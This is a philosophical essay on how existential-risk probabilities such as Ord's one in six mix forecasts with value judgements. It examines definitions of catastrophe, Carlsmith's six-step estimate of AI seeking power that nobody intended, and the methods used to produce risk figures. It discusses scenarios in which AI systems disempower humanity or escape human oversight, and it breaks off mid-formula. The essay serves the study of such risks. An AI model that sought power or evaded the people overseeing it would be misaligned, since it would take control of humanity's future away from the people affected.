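# Numbers, values and scientific authority in claims about existential risk

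## What a risk figure says and what it leaves to judgement

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Scholars disagree about the exact wording of the second part, which covers outcomes that people would live through, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery or a tyranny that never ends. Extinction risk is narrower and covers only outcomes in which no humans survive. Academics have studied these dangers methodically for only a few decades. They usually list asteroid strikes, volcanic eruptions, nuclear war, climate change, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence among the possible causes, and many of them give a risk estimate. A risk estimate is the estimated probability that a defined harm occurs within a stated period. People informally call their own estimate of the risk from AI a p(doom).

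People who publish risk estimates often also recommend something, such as a research programme or a new law. The recommendation rests partly on the number and partly on views about what is good or acceptable. Cremer and Kemp, two researchers in the field, complained in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the number can make the whole recommendation seem scientific, including the parts that did not come from science. They mainly had Toby Ord's estimate in mind.

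### Ord's one in six

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020), a moral philosopher at Oxford, put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. In a table of best guesses for each hazard, he gave asteroids and comets about one in a million, supervolcanoes one in 10,000, nuclear war and climate change one in 1,000 each, engineered pandemics one in 30, and AI that does not share human goals one in 10, which is more than half of the total.

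Ord meant the estimates in his table of risks to give only the right order of magnitude, roughly the nearest power of ten, and warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. In a podcast interview from the week of publication, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he said he had used the table to separate his own subjective estimates from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book. He said that people who read his two pages on a hazard did not have to accept his number, but he supposed they would want to know what he thought.

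Some of his other qualifications change what the figure means. Ord guessed that the risk would be about one in three if the world carried on as it was, and he halved that to one in six because he expected people to respond as the dangers became obvious. The figure also includes outcomes in which people survive, though newspapers have often reported it as the chance that everyone dies. Ord told his interviewers that he was not claiming an extinction risk from AI at all, since a system that went badly wrong might not aim to kill everyone. He counted the outcome as an existential catastrophe because people would have lost control of their future.

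Ord published numbers despite all this because he thought words were worse. Some readers take "highly unlikely" to mean one in four and others take it to mean one in 50, so much of the work that went into an assessment can be lost. The meaning also shifts with the stakes. People hear "highly unlikely" as "small enough to set aside", which is misleading when a danger might be worth preventing even at one in 1,000. And nobody can compare or combine adjectives. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that it would have been "almost irresponsible" to write a whole book on the subject and offer only qualitative terms.

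### What kind of probability it is

Rowe and Beard (2018) point out in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that claims about existential risk can contain different kinds of probability. A frequency-based probability is the proportion of similar cases in which something happens. A fair die, for example, shows a three in about a sixth of a large number of throws. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, a data scientist's article on Ord's estimate, extends the idea to weather forecasts. Tomorrow happens only once, but forecasters issue many forecasts, and their one-in-six forecasts are well calibrated if rain falls on about one in six of those days. A subjective probability expresses how strongly a person believes something, given their evidence, and doesn't require a series of similar cases. People who reason this way, whom statisticians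 call Bayesians, start with some degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in.

The asteroid entry in Ord's table has frequencies behind it. By his account an asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth in about one century out of 1.5 million, and astronomers have now tracked enough of these objects to cut the chance for the coming century to a hundredth of that at most, or one in 150 million. Jean-Marc Salotti, who in 2022 worked from the record of impacts on the Moon, arrived at about one in 300 million for an extinction-level hit. Those two results are within a factor of two of each other. (Ord's own entry is much higher, presumably because it also has to cover comets, smaller asteroids and doubt about who would survive.)

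The entry for AI has no comparable basis. Ord reached 10% by multiplying two guesses, a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. The first guess draws on surveys of AI researchers. Ord said in the interview that a reasonable figure for the second might lie anywhere between 5% and 95%. With the first guess kept at 50%, the risk from AI would then be anywhere between 2.5% and 47.5%, a much wider range than the threefold margin in the book. In *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, a reviewer of *The Precipice* notes that the total is just as sensitive to method, and could be one in 1,000 instead of one in six depending on how sceptical one should be about unprecedented events.

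The data scientist's article suggests reading subjective probabilities as a kind of ranking, without taking the actual numbers at face value. This reading seems too weak for how people use them. AI would rank above asteroids whether its risk was one in 10 or one in 10,000, and hardly anyone thinks those two figures would justify the same effort.

So the entries deserve different degrees of belief. A claim has warranted authority when it rests on evidence or a tested method, which gives people with no time to check it a reason to accept it. The form of the claim adds no such authority. Yet the asteroid and AI entries appear in the same column and notation, although telescope observations support the first and the second comes from multiplying two guesses. The column also includes a figure of one in 30 for dangers that nobody has yet foreseen. Ord admitted to having "less ability to defend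 in that direction" about why this figure was not higher, but a reader who sees the table without the interview will not know this.

### From a probability to an obligation

Even if the figure were perfect, the argument "there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, so we must act" would need further premises, because it moves from a claim about what may happen to a value judgement, a judgement about what is good, bad, owed or acceptable. Two people can agree that there is a 10% chance of rain and still differ over whether to go back for an umbrella, without either being wrong about the weather. Ord argues for his premises in *The Precipice*, where he calls safeguarding humanity's future "the defining challenge of our time" and gives a chapter to the ethics of it, though people who quote the figure usually leave that chapter out.

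One missing premise is how bad the outcome would be. Nearly everyone agrees that the deaths would be terrible if humanity ended, which can make this premise look too obvious to mention, but people disagree about the rest of the loss. One of Ord's arguments counts the trillions of future people who would never get to live good lives. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, locates the wrong in the suffering and trauma that extinction could cause, not in the absence of future people. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes another view, on which adding happy lives to the world is not in itself good but adding miserable ones is bad. Someone who holds that view could think a peaceful end to humanity better than its continuation. All of these people could accept one in six as the probability and still disagree enormously about how much it would be worth spending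 to reduce it.

Then there is the question of what one may sacrifice. Suppose that a programme would reduce a 10% risk to 9%. A person who decides by expected value (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed) will support the programme if one hundredth of the loss is greater than the cost. The 10% does not appear in that comparison. What matters is the reduction of one percentage point, which is a separate empirical claim, and the sizes of the loss and the cost, which depend on value judgements. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four members of the effective altruism movement wrote about the chapter containing Ord's table, faults him on this point: he devotes a good part of the book to how likely each catastrophe is and hardly any effort to how far people could reduce it. (Effective altruists try to direct money and work to where they do the most good,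 and Ord helped to found the movement.)

Reducing a risk can also require sacrifices other than money. Ord ranks AI as the largest danger, but Cremer and Kemp observe that he recommends research into making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping its development. Someone who accepted the same one in 10 estimate but had less hope for the technology could well prefer a moratorium. Cremer and Kemp also cite an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that discusses ubiquitous surveillance as a defence against catastrophic inventions. Even with a more accurate estimate of the danger, people would still have to judge how much liberty to give up for a percentage point of safety.

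Even people who agree on what is at stake and what reducing the risk would require may dispute who gets to decide. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, lists among the main ethical issues who should define risk, who should evaluate it and by which rules, and when it is acceptable to impose a risk on society. She contrasts the hazards of a fatty diet, which people more or less choose, with those of a liquefied gas facility, which others tend to impose on them. Nearly everyone who faces an existential risk is, like the facility's neighbours, exposed to it without having chosen it, and the same is true of many of the remedies. Consent is hard to obtain from eight billion people, and Hansson (2013), in *Risk*, treats it as an open question whether an exposed person's consent would be enough to justify the exposure. Ord argues that once "we" have got humanity out of danger, there will be time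 to work out what future to aim for, but Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" is.

### The dispute over what numbers do

When they wrote their paper, Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the criticism came from people who thought the subject vital. They argue that lay readers inevitably take a number as a sign of scientific credibility, but that it is unclear how anyone could evaluate the accuracy of Ord's estimates or whether his method is good enough to earn that credibility. Calculating what it is worth to prevent an existential catastrophe also requires choosing a conception of value, and the result does not show that choice. They conclude that numbers can make personal intuitions and unrepresentative moral preferences appear objective. They mean the preferences of people who want a vast, technologically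 advanced future with as much happiness in it as possible. As evidence that few share these preferences, they cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of views that judge acts by their results. Those who want to maximise total happiness are a smaller group within it.

This argument combines a complaint about intuitive probabilities with one about moral preferences, and the two are better kept apart. Ord's 50% for the arrival of superhuman AI may be a poor guess, but someone with quite different morals could share it, and a survey of philosophers' ethics has no bearing on whether it is right. The moral complaint applies more strongly to the choice of which outcomes count as catastrophes and to the priorities people derive from the total. Cremer and Kemp give no evidence for their premise about lay readers, which psychologists could test.

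Defenders of risk estimates argue nearly the opposite, that judgements are easier to challenge when they are stated as figures than when they are put in vague language. "I'd love to be pinned down, to lay my cards on the table," Ord writes, so that others can see whether improvements are possible. For example, he gave both factors behind his AI figure, so a critic who thinks that humans would keep control nine times out of ten can replace his 20% with 10%, get a risk of 5%, and know exactly where the disagreement lies. The critic could not do this if Ord had written only "a serious risk". Some years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord went back over four of the largest risks and explained why he thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear weapons had risen.

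The defence is a good one for probabilities but much weaker for values. Someone who sees 0.5 multiplied by 0.2 can challenge either factor, but cannot tell from the calculation that Ord has counted humanity's loss of control in the same total as everybody's death, let alone why that total should decide what governments do first. Not everyone sympathetic to the project accepts the defence even for probabilities. *A critique of The Precipice* had four writers, who could not agree on whether unreliable numbers are better than none or only produce false confidence.

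Many philosophers of science would say that estimates were never fully separable from values. They distinguish two sorts of value. Cognitive values, such as accuracy and simplicity, are standards internal to inquiry. A researcher fitting a curve to data may have to choose between a complicated curve that passes close to the points and a simple one that fits them less closely, and few people think this makes science less objective. Contextual values are moral, personal or political, such as justice or the conservation of nature. *Scientific Objectivity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the value-free ideal, which holds that scientists should keep contextual values out of the core of their work, gathering evidence and accepting or rejecting hypotheses, though such values may guide what they study and how others apply the results.

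Some philosophers still defend the ideal of value-free science as a guard against individual and institutional interests. Critics reply that scientists cannot live up to it. Researchers have to decide how much evidence is enough, and the harm a mistake would do seems relevant to that decision. They also use terms such as "dangerous technology", which both describe and evaluate. Philosophers who study risk analysis have found similar value judgements in practice. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk assessment*, uses the example of discounting, in which an analyst gives future harms less weight than present ones. Discounting assumes an answer about what rights future generations have, though it looks like a step in the arithmetic.

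Cremer and Kemp concede that risk analysis will always be at least partly subjective and value-laden, and they ask for precise definitions and openly stated assumptions, with the ethics kept separate where possible. If critics of the value-free ideal are right, respectable sciences also contain value judgements, so their presence in Ord's estimate does not by itself discredit it. But someone estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe has to rely more on judgement than a toxicologist does, because there is very little comparable experimental evidence to check the estimate against.

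Some of that judgement comes before any estimate. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, collects the technical senses of "risk". It can mean an unwanted event that may or may not occur, the cause of such an event, its probability, or its statistical expectation value. All four senses refer to an unwanted event, so somebody has to decide what is unwanted before calculating anything.

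## How the definition of the catastrophe brings values into the estimate

Most researchers have taken their definition of existential risk from Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its ...". People can usually agree on whether a species has died out, but they often disagree about whether it has lost its potential, because that depends on what it could have done and how much of that was worth doing.

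### From posthumanity to lost potential

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts existential risks into four categories. A "bang" is sudden extinction. The others all refer to posthumanity, a future stage in which people have used technology to go far beyond present human abilities. In a "crunch", human life continues but never reaches that stage. In a "shriek", it reaches posthumanity, but only in a narrow form of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value. Someone with no wish for a posthuman future would have little reason to regard a crunch as a catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledged that even counting bangs as catastrophes involves an assumption. He wrote that if it really were better not to exist, humanity's choosing to die out should not count as an existential disaster.

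Eleven years later he replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", by which he meant economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest level anyone could feasibly reach. In Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), an existential risk threatens either premature extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", where "its" again refers to intelligent life from Earth. The new categories are:

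- human extinction before technological maturity
- permanent stagnation, in which people survive but never reach maturity
- flawed realisation, in which they reach it in a way that allows only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can put right
- subsequent ruination, in which they reach it with good prospects and then lose them for good.

Bostrom says that the criteria for extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive, while those for the other two categories of existential risk are normative, which makes existential risk "in part an evaluative notion". He compares it to democracy. One can tell without a political theory that a black hole is not a democracy, but classifying some other cases requires taking a stand on a question of value.

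Calling it a catastrophe when a civilisation fails to reach technological maturity seems to require a moral judgement, even if an engineer could perhaps check whether it had reached maturity without making one. Bostrom's reason is that mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives, which is a reason only for people who think that such lives add value by existing. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) describes how such definitions are generally made. A philosopher starts with an evaluative definition and replaces the evaluative words with descriptive ones that seem to pick out the important cases. The choice of words depends on the philosopher's own beliefs about what is valuable, so somebody with other beliefs may find that the new definition picks out the wrong cases.

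In Cremer and Kemp's example, the definition of existential catastrophe would cover both extinction in a nuclear war and a society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress.

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord raised a different objection to Bostrom's definition in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015). They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. They think this should count as an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons to avoid it as they have to avoid the others. But it would be odd to call it one if humanity later escaped, since the loss would not have been permanent. They proposed counting anything that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Under this definition, the regime's takeover counts, and if the hope of escape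 later disappears, that counts as a second catastrophe. By "value" they mean whatever we care about and want in the world.

In *The Precipice*, Ord returned to the concept of potential, defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He deliberately left open how the set of possible futures determines that potential. His one-in-six estimate is the probability of an existential catastrophe under this definition.

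### Before the fact and after it

Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, sorts these proposals by when one judges the loss. If one judges it after the fact, an existential catastrophe is an event that actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. People living under a new world dictatorship could then never be certain that they had been through one, because the regime might still fall. This definition would also count helping a stranger across the road as an existential catastrophe if it changed who met whom and so led by chance to a permanent tyranny a century later.

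Judged before the fact, what matters is the loss of expected value. Greaves's simplest version of this says that an event $C$ is an existential catastrophe if

$$E[V] - E[V \mid C] > \alpha\,(E[V] - E[V \mid X])$$

Here $E[V]$ is the expected value of the future as things stand, $E[V \mid C]$ is the expected value given that $C$ happens, and $X$ is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. The bracket on the right is therefore the expected value that would be lost if humanity went extinct, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of it that an event has to destroy to count. Greaves suggests that $\alpha$ could be 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable. She thinks this vagueness is desirable, because the concept is vague in the same way. The vagueness may be fine in a concept, but it makes it awkward to assign a probability to the catastrophe.

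The formula can also give the wrong result when people learn of a past harm. Suppose people under a dictatorship discover that it has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow. Their expectations for the future collapse on the day they find out, so the formula counts the discovery as an existential catastrophe, although the harm happened earlier. Greaves therefore adjusts the probabilities to reflect what an event causes rather than what one would learn from it.

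Greaves is less happy with the term "potential". If humanity's potential is the value of the best future still open to it, then a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown leaves that potential intact and would not count as an existential catastrophe. Ord considered another reading, in which potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible policy. This reading also excludes permanent tyrannies, which are alarming because nobody expects humanity to follow the best policy under them. Greaves concludes that "potential", on its best understanding, means expected value. If she is right, Ord's wording does not avoid the question of what is valuable.

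### One set of beliefs, several totals

An invented case shows how much the choice of definition can matter. Over the next hundred years, Maya sees a 3% chance of extinction, a 6% chance of a lasting stagnation in which people live decently but never develop much further, and a 4% chance of a worldwide tyranny that never ends. She thinks at most one of these will happen. In her opinion, stagnation would reduce the expected value of the future by 60% and tyranny by 95%.

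| What counts as an existential catastrophe | Outcomes included | Maya's total |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | Extinction | 3% |
| Any of the four classes in Bostrom's later typology | All three | 13% |
| Loss of at least 50% of expected value | All three | 13% |
| Loss of at least 90% of expected value | Extinction and tyranny | 7% |

Maya's highest total is more than four times her lowest, though she hasn't changed her mind about anything. Her brother accepts all three of her probabilities but thinks a decent and stable world would be nearly as good as any other future. For him stagnation would lose only 10% of the future's value, so his total is 7% whether the threshold is 50% or 90%. If Maya tells a journalist 13% and her brother says 7%, they will seem to disagree about how dangerous the century is.

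The estimate also depends on when the loss is judged. Suppose Maya gives the tyranny a one in four chance of collapsing. It would still destroy about 70% of expected value at the moment it began, which is above the 50% threshold, so her total stays at 13%. If she judged the loss after the fact, only a tyranny that lasted would count, and her total would fall to 12%. If potential means the best future still open, the tyranny would not count at all.

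People who write about existential risk sometimes use an estimate for one set of outcomes as an estimate for another. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical. He supported this in a footnote with two figures for extinction alone: a median of 19% from an informal poll of mainly academic experts, and 9.5%, which follows from an assumption in the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. By his definition, total existential risk should also include stagnation, flawed realisation and ruination.

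### Whether a risk estimate is a mixed claim

Philosophers of science have studied the same problem in other fields. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Anna Alexandrova calls a claim mixed if it is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential (concerning what is good for a person), political or aesthetic judgement about the nature of that variable. One of her examples is the finding that long commutes go with lower well-being. To test this, psychologists must decide whether well-being is a surplus of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, satisfaction with one's life, or flourishing, which is partly a decision about what is good for people. They may not notice that they are making this decision, because they can use the questionnaire that the founders of their research programme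 chose.

Alexandrova separates this from the question of how much evidence to demand before accepting a hypothesis. The claim about commuting would still be mixed even if moral considerations did not affect the standard of proof.

"The probability of existential catastrophe this century is one in six" clearly meets Alexandrova's condition about values, since Ord's definition presupposes a view of which futures are worth having. It fits her other condition less well, because a bare probability does not relate two variables. This matters little, because Alexandrova says that she refers to causal claims only for simplicity and that measures and whole theories can also be mixed. The claim "advanced AI raises the probability of existential catastrophe" meets both conditions. An estimate of extinction risk, by contrast, mostly does not meet the condition about values.

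In one way, estimates of existential risk depend on values even more than the science of well-being does. Once psychologists have decided to measure well-being as life satisfaction, they can hand out a questionnaire and add up the answers without drawing further on their own ideas of a good life. Someone estimating the chance of losing "a large fraction of expected value" has no such questionnaire and must judge the worth of each outcome while making the estimate.

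Developing an idea from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, Peters (2020) replies to Alexandrova in *Values in science* that scientists can turn a mixed claim into a conditional one. They can say, for example, that if well-being means life satisfaction, long commutes go with lower well-being. A reader can accept this and still think that life satisfaction is a poor account of well-being. Alexandrova had already objected that the conditional only moves the value judgement to an earlier stage, when somebody has to choose the definition. She also thought that leaving this choice to others would waste what scientists learn about values from their work. Developmental psychologists, for example, regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they know what happens to orphans in institutions. Peters answers that philosophers or elected decision-makers who ignored such knowledge would be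 doing their job badly, but that this is no reason to let scientists choose the definition instead.

Peters's argument is the stronger one for risk estimates. AI researchers' knowledge of AI helps them judge how a takeover might go, but it is hard to see how it helps them judge whether a static society would be a tragedy. Maya could say that her figure is 3% if "existential catastrophe" means extinction, and 13% if it also covers stagnation and tyranny. Her brother could accept both statements. But conditional estimates like these need a precise enough definition, and "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" is not one until someone says what that potential is.

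### Carlsmith's sixth step

Most people who state a p(doom) give a single figure, so readers cannot separate the forecast from the moral judgement. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, separated the two in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated how likely it was that by 2070 AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. He broke the question into six steps, one of which was the moral judgement, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened.

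| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand what power over humans would bring them, and beat the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek unintended power than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
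| Some of the systems in use seek power in harmful ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He reported the result as about 5%. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%, without changing the six original probabilities.

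Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified. If machines had taken permanent control by then, anyone still able to investigate could confirm that the first five steps had happened. To judge whether the outcome was an existential catastrophe, they would also have to compare the value of the machines' future with that of the futures people might otherwise have had, because Carlsmith defines such a catastrophe roughly as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take.

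Some of that comparison is empirical. Carlsmith mentions that highly intelligent systems might tend to arrive at similar goals, and that the machines might be conscious and enjoy their existence. Knowing whether these things were true would not settle the matter, because two people could agree that the machines were conscious and contented and still disagree about whether this made up for what humans had lost. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI may turn out to be the right path for humanity, but that people should choose it deliberately and not have it forced on them.

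So the 95% is largely Carlsmith's confidence in a moral judgement, and he says of it, "I haven't thought about this one very much". It makes almost no difference to his own total, which would be 5.4% without it, but a different judgement could change the total a lot. A reader who agreed with Carlsmith on every question about technology and politics, but thought that a future under the machines was as likely as not to be fine, would put 50% in the last row and get 2.7%.

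Bostrom thinks it is reasonable to give a moral claim a probability. He argues that people who are unsure whether an outcome would be bad should treat it as a risk, just as they do when they are unsure whether it will happen. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish and knew exactly what they would get, there would still be an existential risk, because the future they chose might be terrible in some way they had failed to see. Treating moral doubt as a risk is a sensible way for a person to make up their own mind, but it makes a forecast confusing, because "5%" may then partly express doubts about ethics, and a reader will probably take it as a statement about what is going to happen.

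Readers can remove the last row, Carlsmith's sixth step, from his estimate. Ord's calculation for AI has no row for this step and ends with humanity losing control of its future, which amounts to giving the step a probability of 100%.

### Studying extinction apart from its ethics

Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's definition to its successors in one respect, which is that its values are explicit. Readers can see the term "technological maturity" and object to it. The later definitions use "value" and "potential", which sound neutral, so researchers can fill them with personal ideals without anyone noticing, including themselves. This criticism combines two dangers that Alexandrova sees in mixed claims. Scientists may fail to mention the value judgements a finding depends on (Peters calls this inattention), and they may build in a view that the people concerned have good reason to reject (imposition).

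As evidence, Cremer and Kemp cite the last chapter of *The Precipice*, where Ord writes admiringly and at length about expansion into space. Ord also counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and they object that he does not explain why humanity would need farming to fulfil its potential. They add that the definitions don't specify how much of humanity's potential must be lost, or how sure one must be that the loss is permanent. Without these details, they argue, two analysts using the same definition have no way to reproduce each other's results. This criticism is fair, and Greaves's indifference between 50% and 90% supports it. The evidence about Ord is weaker. It shows what kind of future he hopes for, but Cremer and Kemp do not work out how much his one-in-six estimate would change if he hoped for a different one.

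Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject into four fields. One would study what is good or bad about human extinction, and another would compare different forms of society and the futures they might lead to. Both are mainly philosophy. The other two would examine the causes and probability of global catastrophes and of extinction, and Cremer and Kemp think these two suit scientific risk analysis. They expect some overlap, for instance in judging whether a preventive measure is out of proportion to the danger.

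If the catastrophe is defined as extinction, people who disagree about ethics could share an estimate. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also recommend saying "extinction risk" wherever that term will do, though their reason is that everyone understands it. Extinction still has to be defined. Greaves points out that humanity is bound to die out eventually, so only a premature end can be a catastrophe, and that nothing need be lost if our descendants evolve into another species. She settles on a definition that refers to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life originating on Earth.

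These refinements matter a lot for AI. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life from Earth, in whatever form. If machines killed everyone and then built a civilisation of their own, humanity in his sense would arguably have survived. He could still call the result a flawed realisation, as in his example of a rich future run by machines with no consciousness. But the deaths of eight billion people would then fall under a category he calls normative, instead of one he calls descriptive. Cremer and Kemp would count members of *Homo sapiens*, which is cruder but much easier to check.

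Ord answers the charge that he covertly brings in his own ideals by saying that nobody has to know yet what humanity's potential is. He thinks people can work that out once the danger has passed, in a patient collective discussion he calls the Long Reflection. Bostrom similarly argues that if we are deeply unsure about our ultimate aims, we should preserve our ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer towards it.

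Cremer and Kemp answer that one cannot know which risks to reduce before deciding what they threaten. They concede that almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter and that an asteroid strike would remove many plausibly good options. Beyond such cases, they say, keeping options open must mean keeping good options open, since everyone in the debate wants to close off dystopias. The argument about options seems sound for extinction, and for a tyranny in which nobody can reconsider anything, but it gives much less guidance on stagnation. If people chose after long thought to stop developing new technology, one could say that they had used their freedom to choose or that they had thrown away most of their options. Bostrom leans towards the second description. He includes far greater technological capabilities in the state he wants humanity to reach, and he suggests that permanently ruling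 out the transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe.

The strongest reason not to limit the definition to extinction is that this would leave out so many other disasters. Greaves lists a nuclear war or pandemic after which a few survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, a permanent tyranny, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can support far fewer people. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine an inescapable regime that rules for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills its last subjects. An analyst who counted only extinction would date the catastrophe to the eruption rather than to the start of the regime. Greaves notes that people who doubt that extinction would be enormously bad, perhaps because they care more about preventing suffering than about adding happy lives, are still likely to regard a permanent tyranny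 as an existential catastrophe.

Writers on AI often cover such cases with a general phrase. Benthall (2026) takes the title of *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from one such phrase and asks which outcomes are similarly bad to human extinction. Greaves offers an answer of sorts by using the badness of premature extinction as the benchmark for everything else, but she admits that this works only for people who think premature extinction would be enormously bad. Cremer and Kemp suggest in a footnote that it may be easier to begin by specifying dystopias that would be unacceptable under most theories of value. An analyst could then estimate the chance of a permanent world tyranny, for example, without first deciding what humanity's potential is.

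## How the probabilities are produced and whether they can be tested

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 published claims about the probability of catastrophe from 13 kinds of hazard and examined how people had arrived at them. In 45% of their sources, including every source on AI, the figure rested at least partly on somebody's opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. More recent work on AI has not changed much in this respect. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that researchers usually deal with uncertainty about catastrophic AI risks by describing several scenarios, without modelling the probabilities explicitly.

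Beard and colleagues also gave the methods informal ratings, including these:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting large scientific models, such as climate models | High | High | Very low |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low |
| Structured expert elicitation | High to medium | Medium | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium |
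| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High |

A fault tree is a diagram that works back from a disaster through the combinations of failures that could cause it. A Bayesian network also lets the probability of each event depend on which other events have happened, which suits complicated systems better, but by 2020 nobody had used one to study existential risk directly. In structured expert elicitation, experts typically give estimates, consider each other's reasons and then revise. The methods rated most rigorous all take a lot of time or skill, and most people who study existential risk work alone or in small groups.

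### Records of past events

Extrapolation works well for asteroids, although it gets a low rating as a method. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts but none large enough to threaten civilisation. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain that scientists work out how often impacts of each energy occur and extend the pattern to energies that nobody has observed. The scientists then use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to darken the sky and destroy agriculture worldwide. Either step could go wrong, but both depend on the physical behaviour of rocks and dust, which will not change over the next century.

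People have tried much the same method with less regular hazards. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, whose work Beard and colleagues reviewed, assumed that deaths from biological attacks follow a power law, in which attacks ten times as deadly are always rarer by the same factor. This let them estimate the chance of an attack far worse than any on record. But an attack that killed a billion people might have quite different causes from one that killed ten, in which case there would be no reason to expect both to follow the same power law.

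Records can also be too short or too ambiguous. An event with a 0.4% chance of happening each year has about a two in three chance of not appearing in a century of records, and an analyst who relied on records without it would think it rarer than it is. The risk analyst Gordon Woo suggests also counting near misses, such as asteroids that passed close by. Volcanologists often think that the estimate of supervolcanic eruptions most cited in existential risk research is too pessimistic, although it comes from the geological record. One geophysicist compared two estimates of how often extreme solar storms occur and concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

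Extinction poses a further difficulty, which researchers call the anthropic shadow. If a past catastrophe had killed everybody, nobody would be here to find its traces. Any record people can consult must therefore show that humanity survived, however dangerous the past was.

### One toy model and two answers

When a disaster has no precedent, researchers can sometimes divide it into events that have happened before and multiply their probabilities. Beard and colleagues call this a toy model. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used one in 2014 to estimate the risk from experiments that alter influenza viruses to study how they could spread, and Ron Fouchier used the same model a year later. In this model, an experiment could cause a pandemic if someone in the laboratory caught the virus and biosecurity measures then failed. Laboratories have had both kinds of accident, so both probabilities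 can be based partly on past events.

One result was more than ten million times the other. Because the model multiplies only two factors, the two sides must have differed about 3,000-fold on each, or by even more on one of them. The model doesn't specify which laboratories and decades to count. Fouchier argued that safety standards had generally risen, in which case old accidents would overstate the present danger. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted a moratorium on the research, and Fouchier did research of this kind himself. The model left a lot of room to adjust the figures to suit one side without making an error that a reader could point to, though it doesn't follow that anyone did so.

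Martin Hellman estimated the risk of nuclear war by multiplying the probabilities of four events that could lead to it from a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. According to Beard and colleagues, he openly selected his evidence so as not to seem "alarmist". He was presumably trying to be cautious, but keeping the figure low for this reason means that it partly reflects his judgement of how readers would react.

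### Survival stories

For AI, the events in the chain have no precedents either. Carlsmith's six steps were all conditions for a catastrophe. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) instead list the ways in which humanity might survive and ask how likely it is that all of them fail. They describe four:

- technical plateau, in which scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful
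- cultural plateau, in which humanity bans research that would make it so
- alignment, in which AI becomes extremely powerful but its goals keep it from destroying humanity
- oversight, in which people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They treat these as layers of protection, of which only one has to work. Writing $T$, $C$, $A$ and $O$ for the success of the four layers, and $\neg$ for "not", they get

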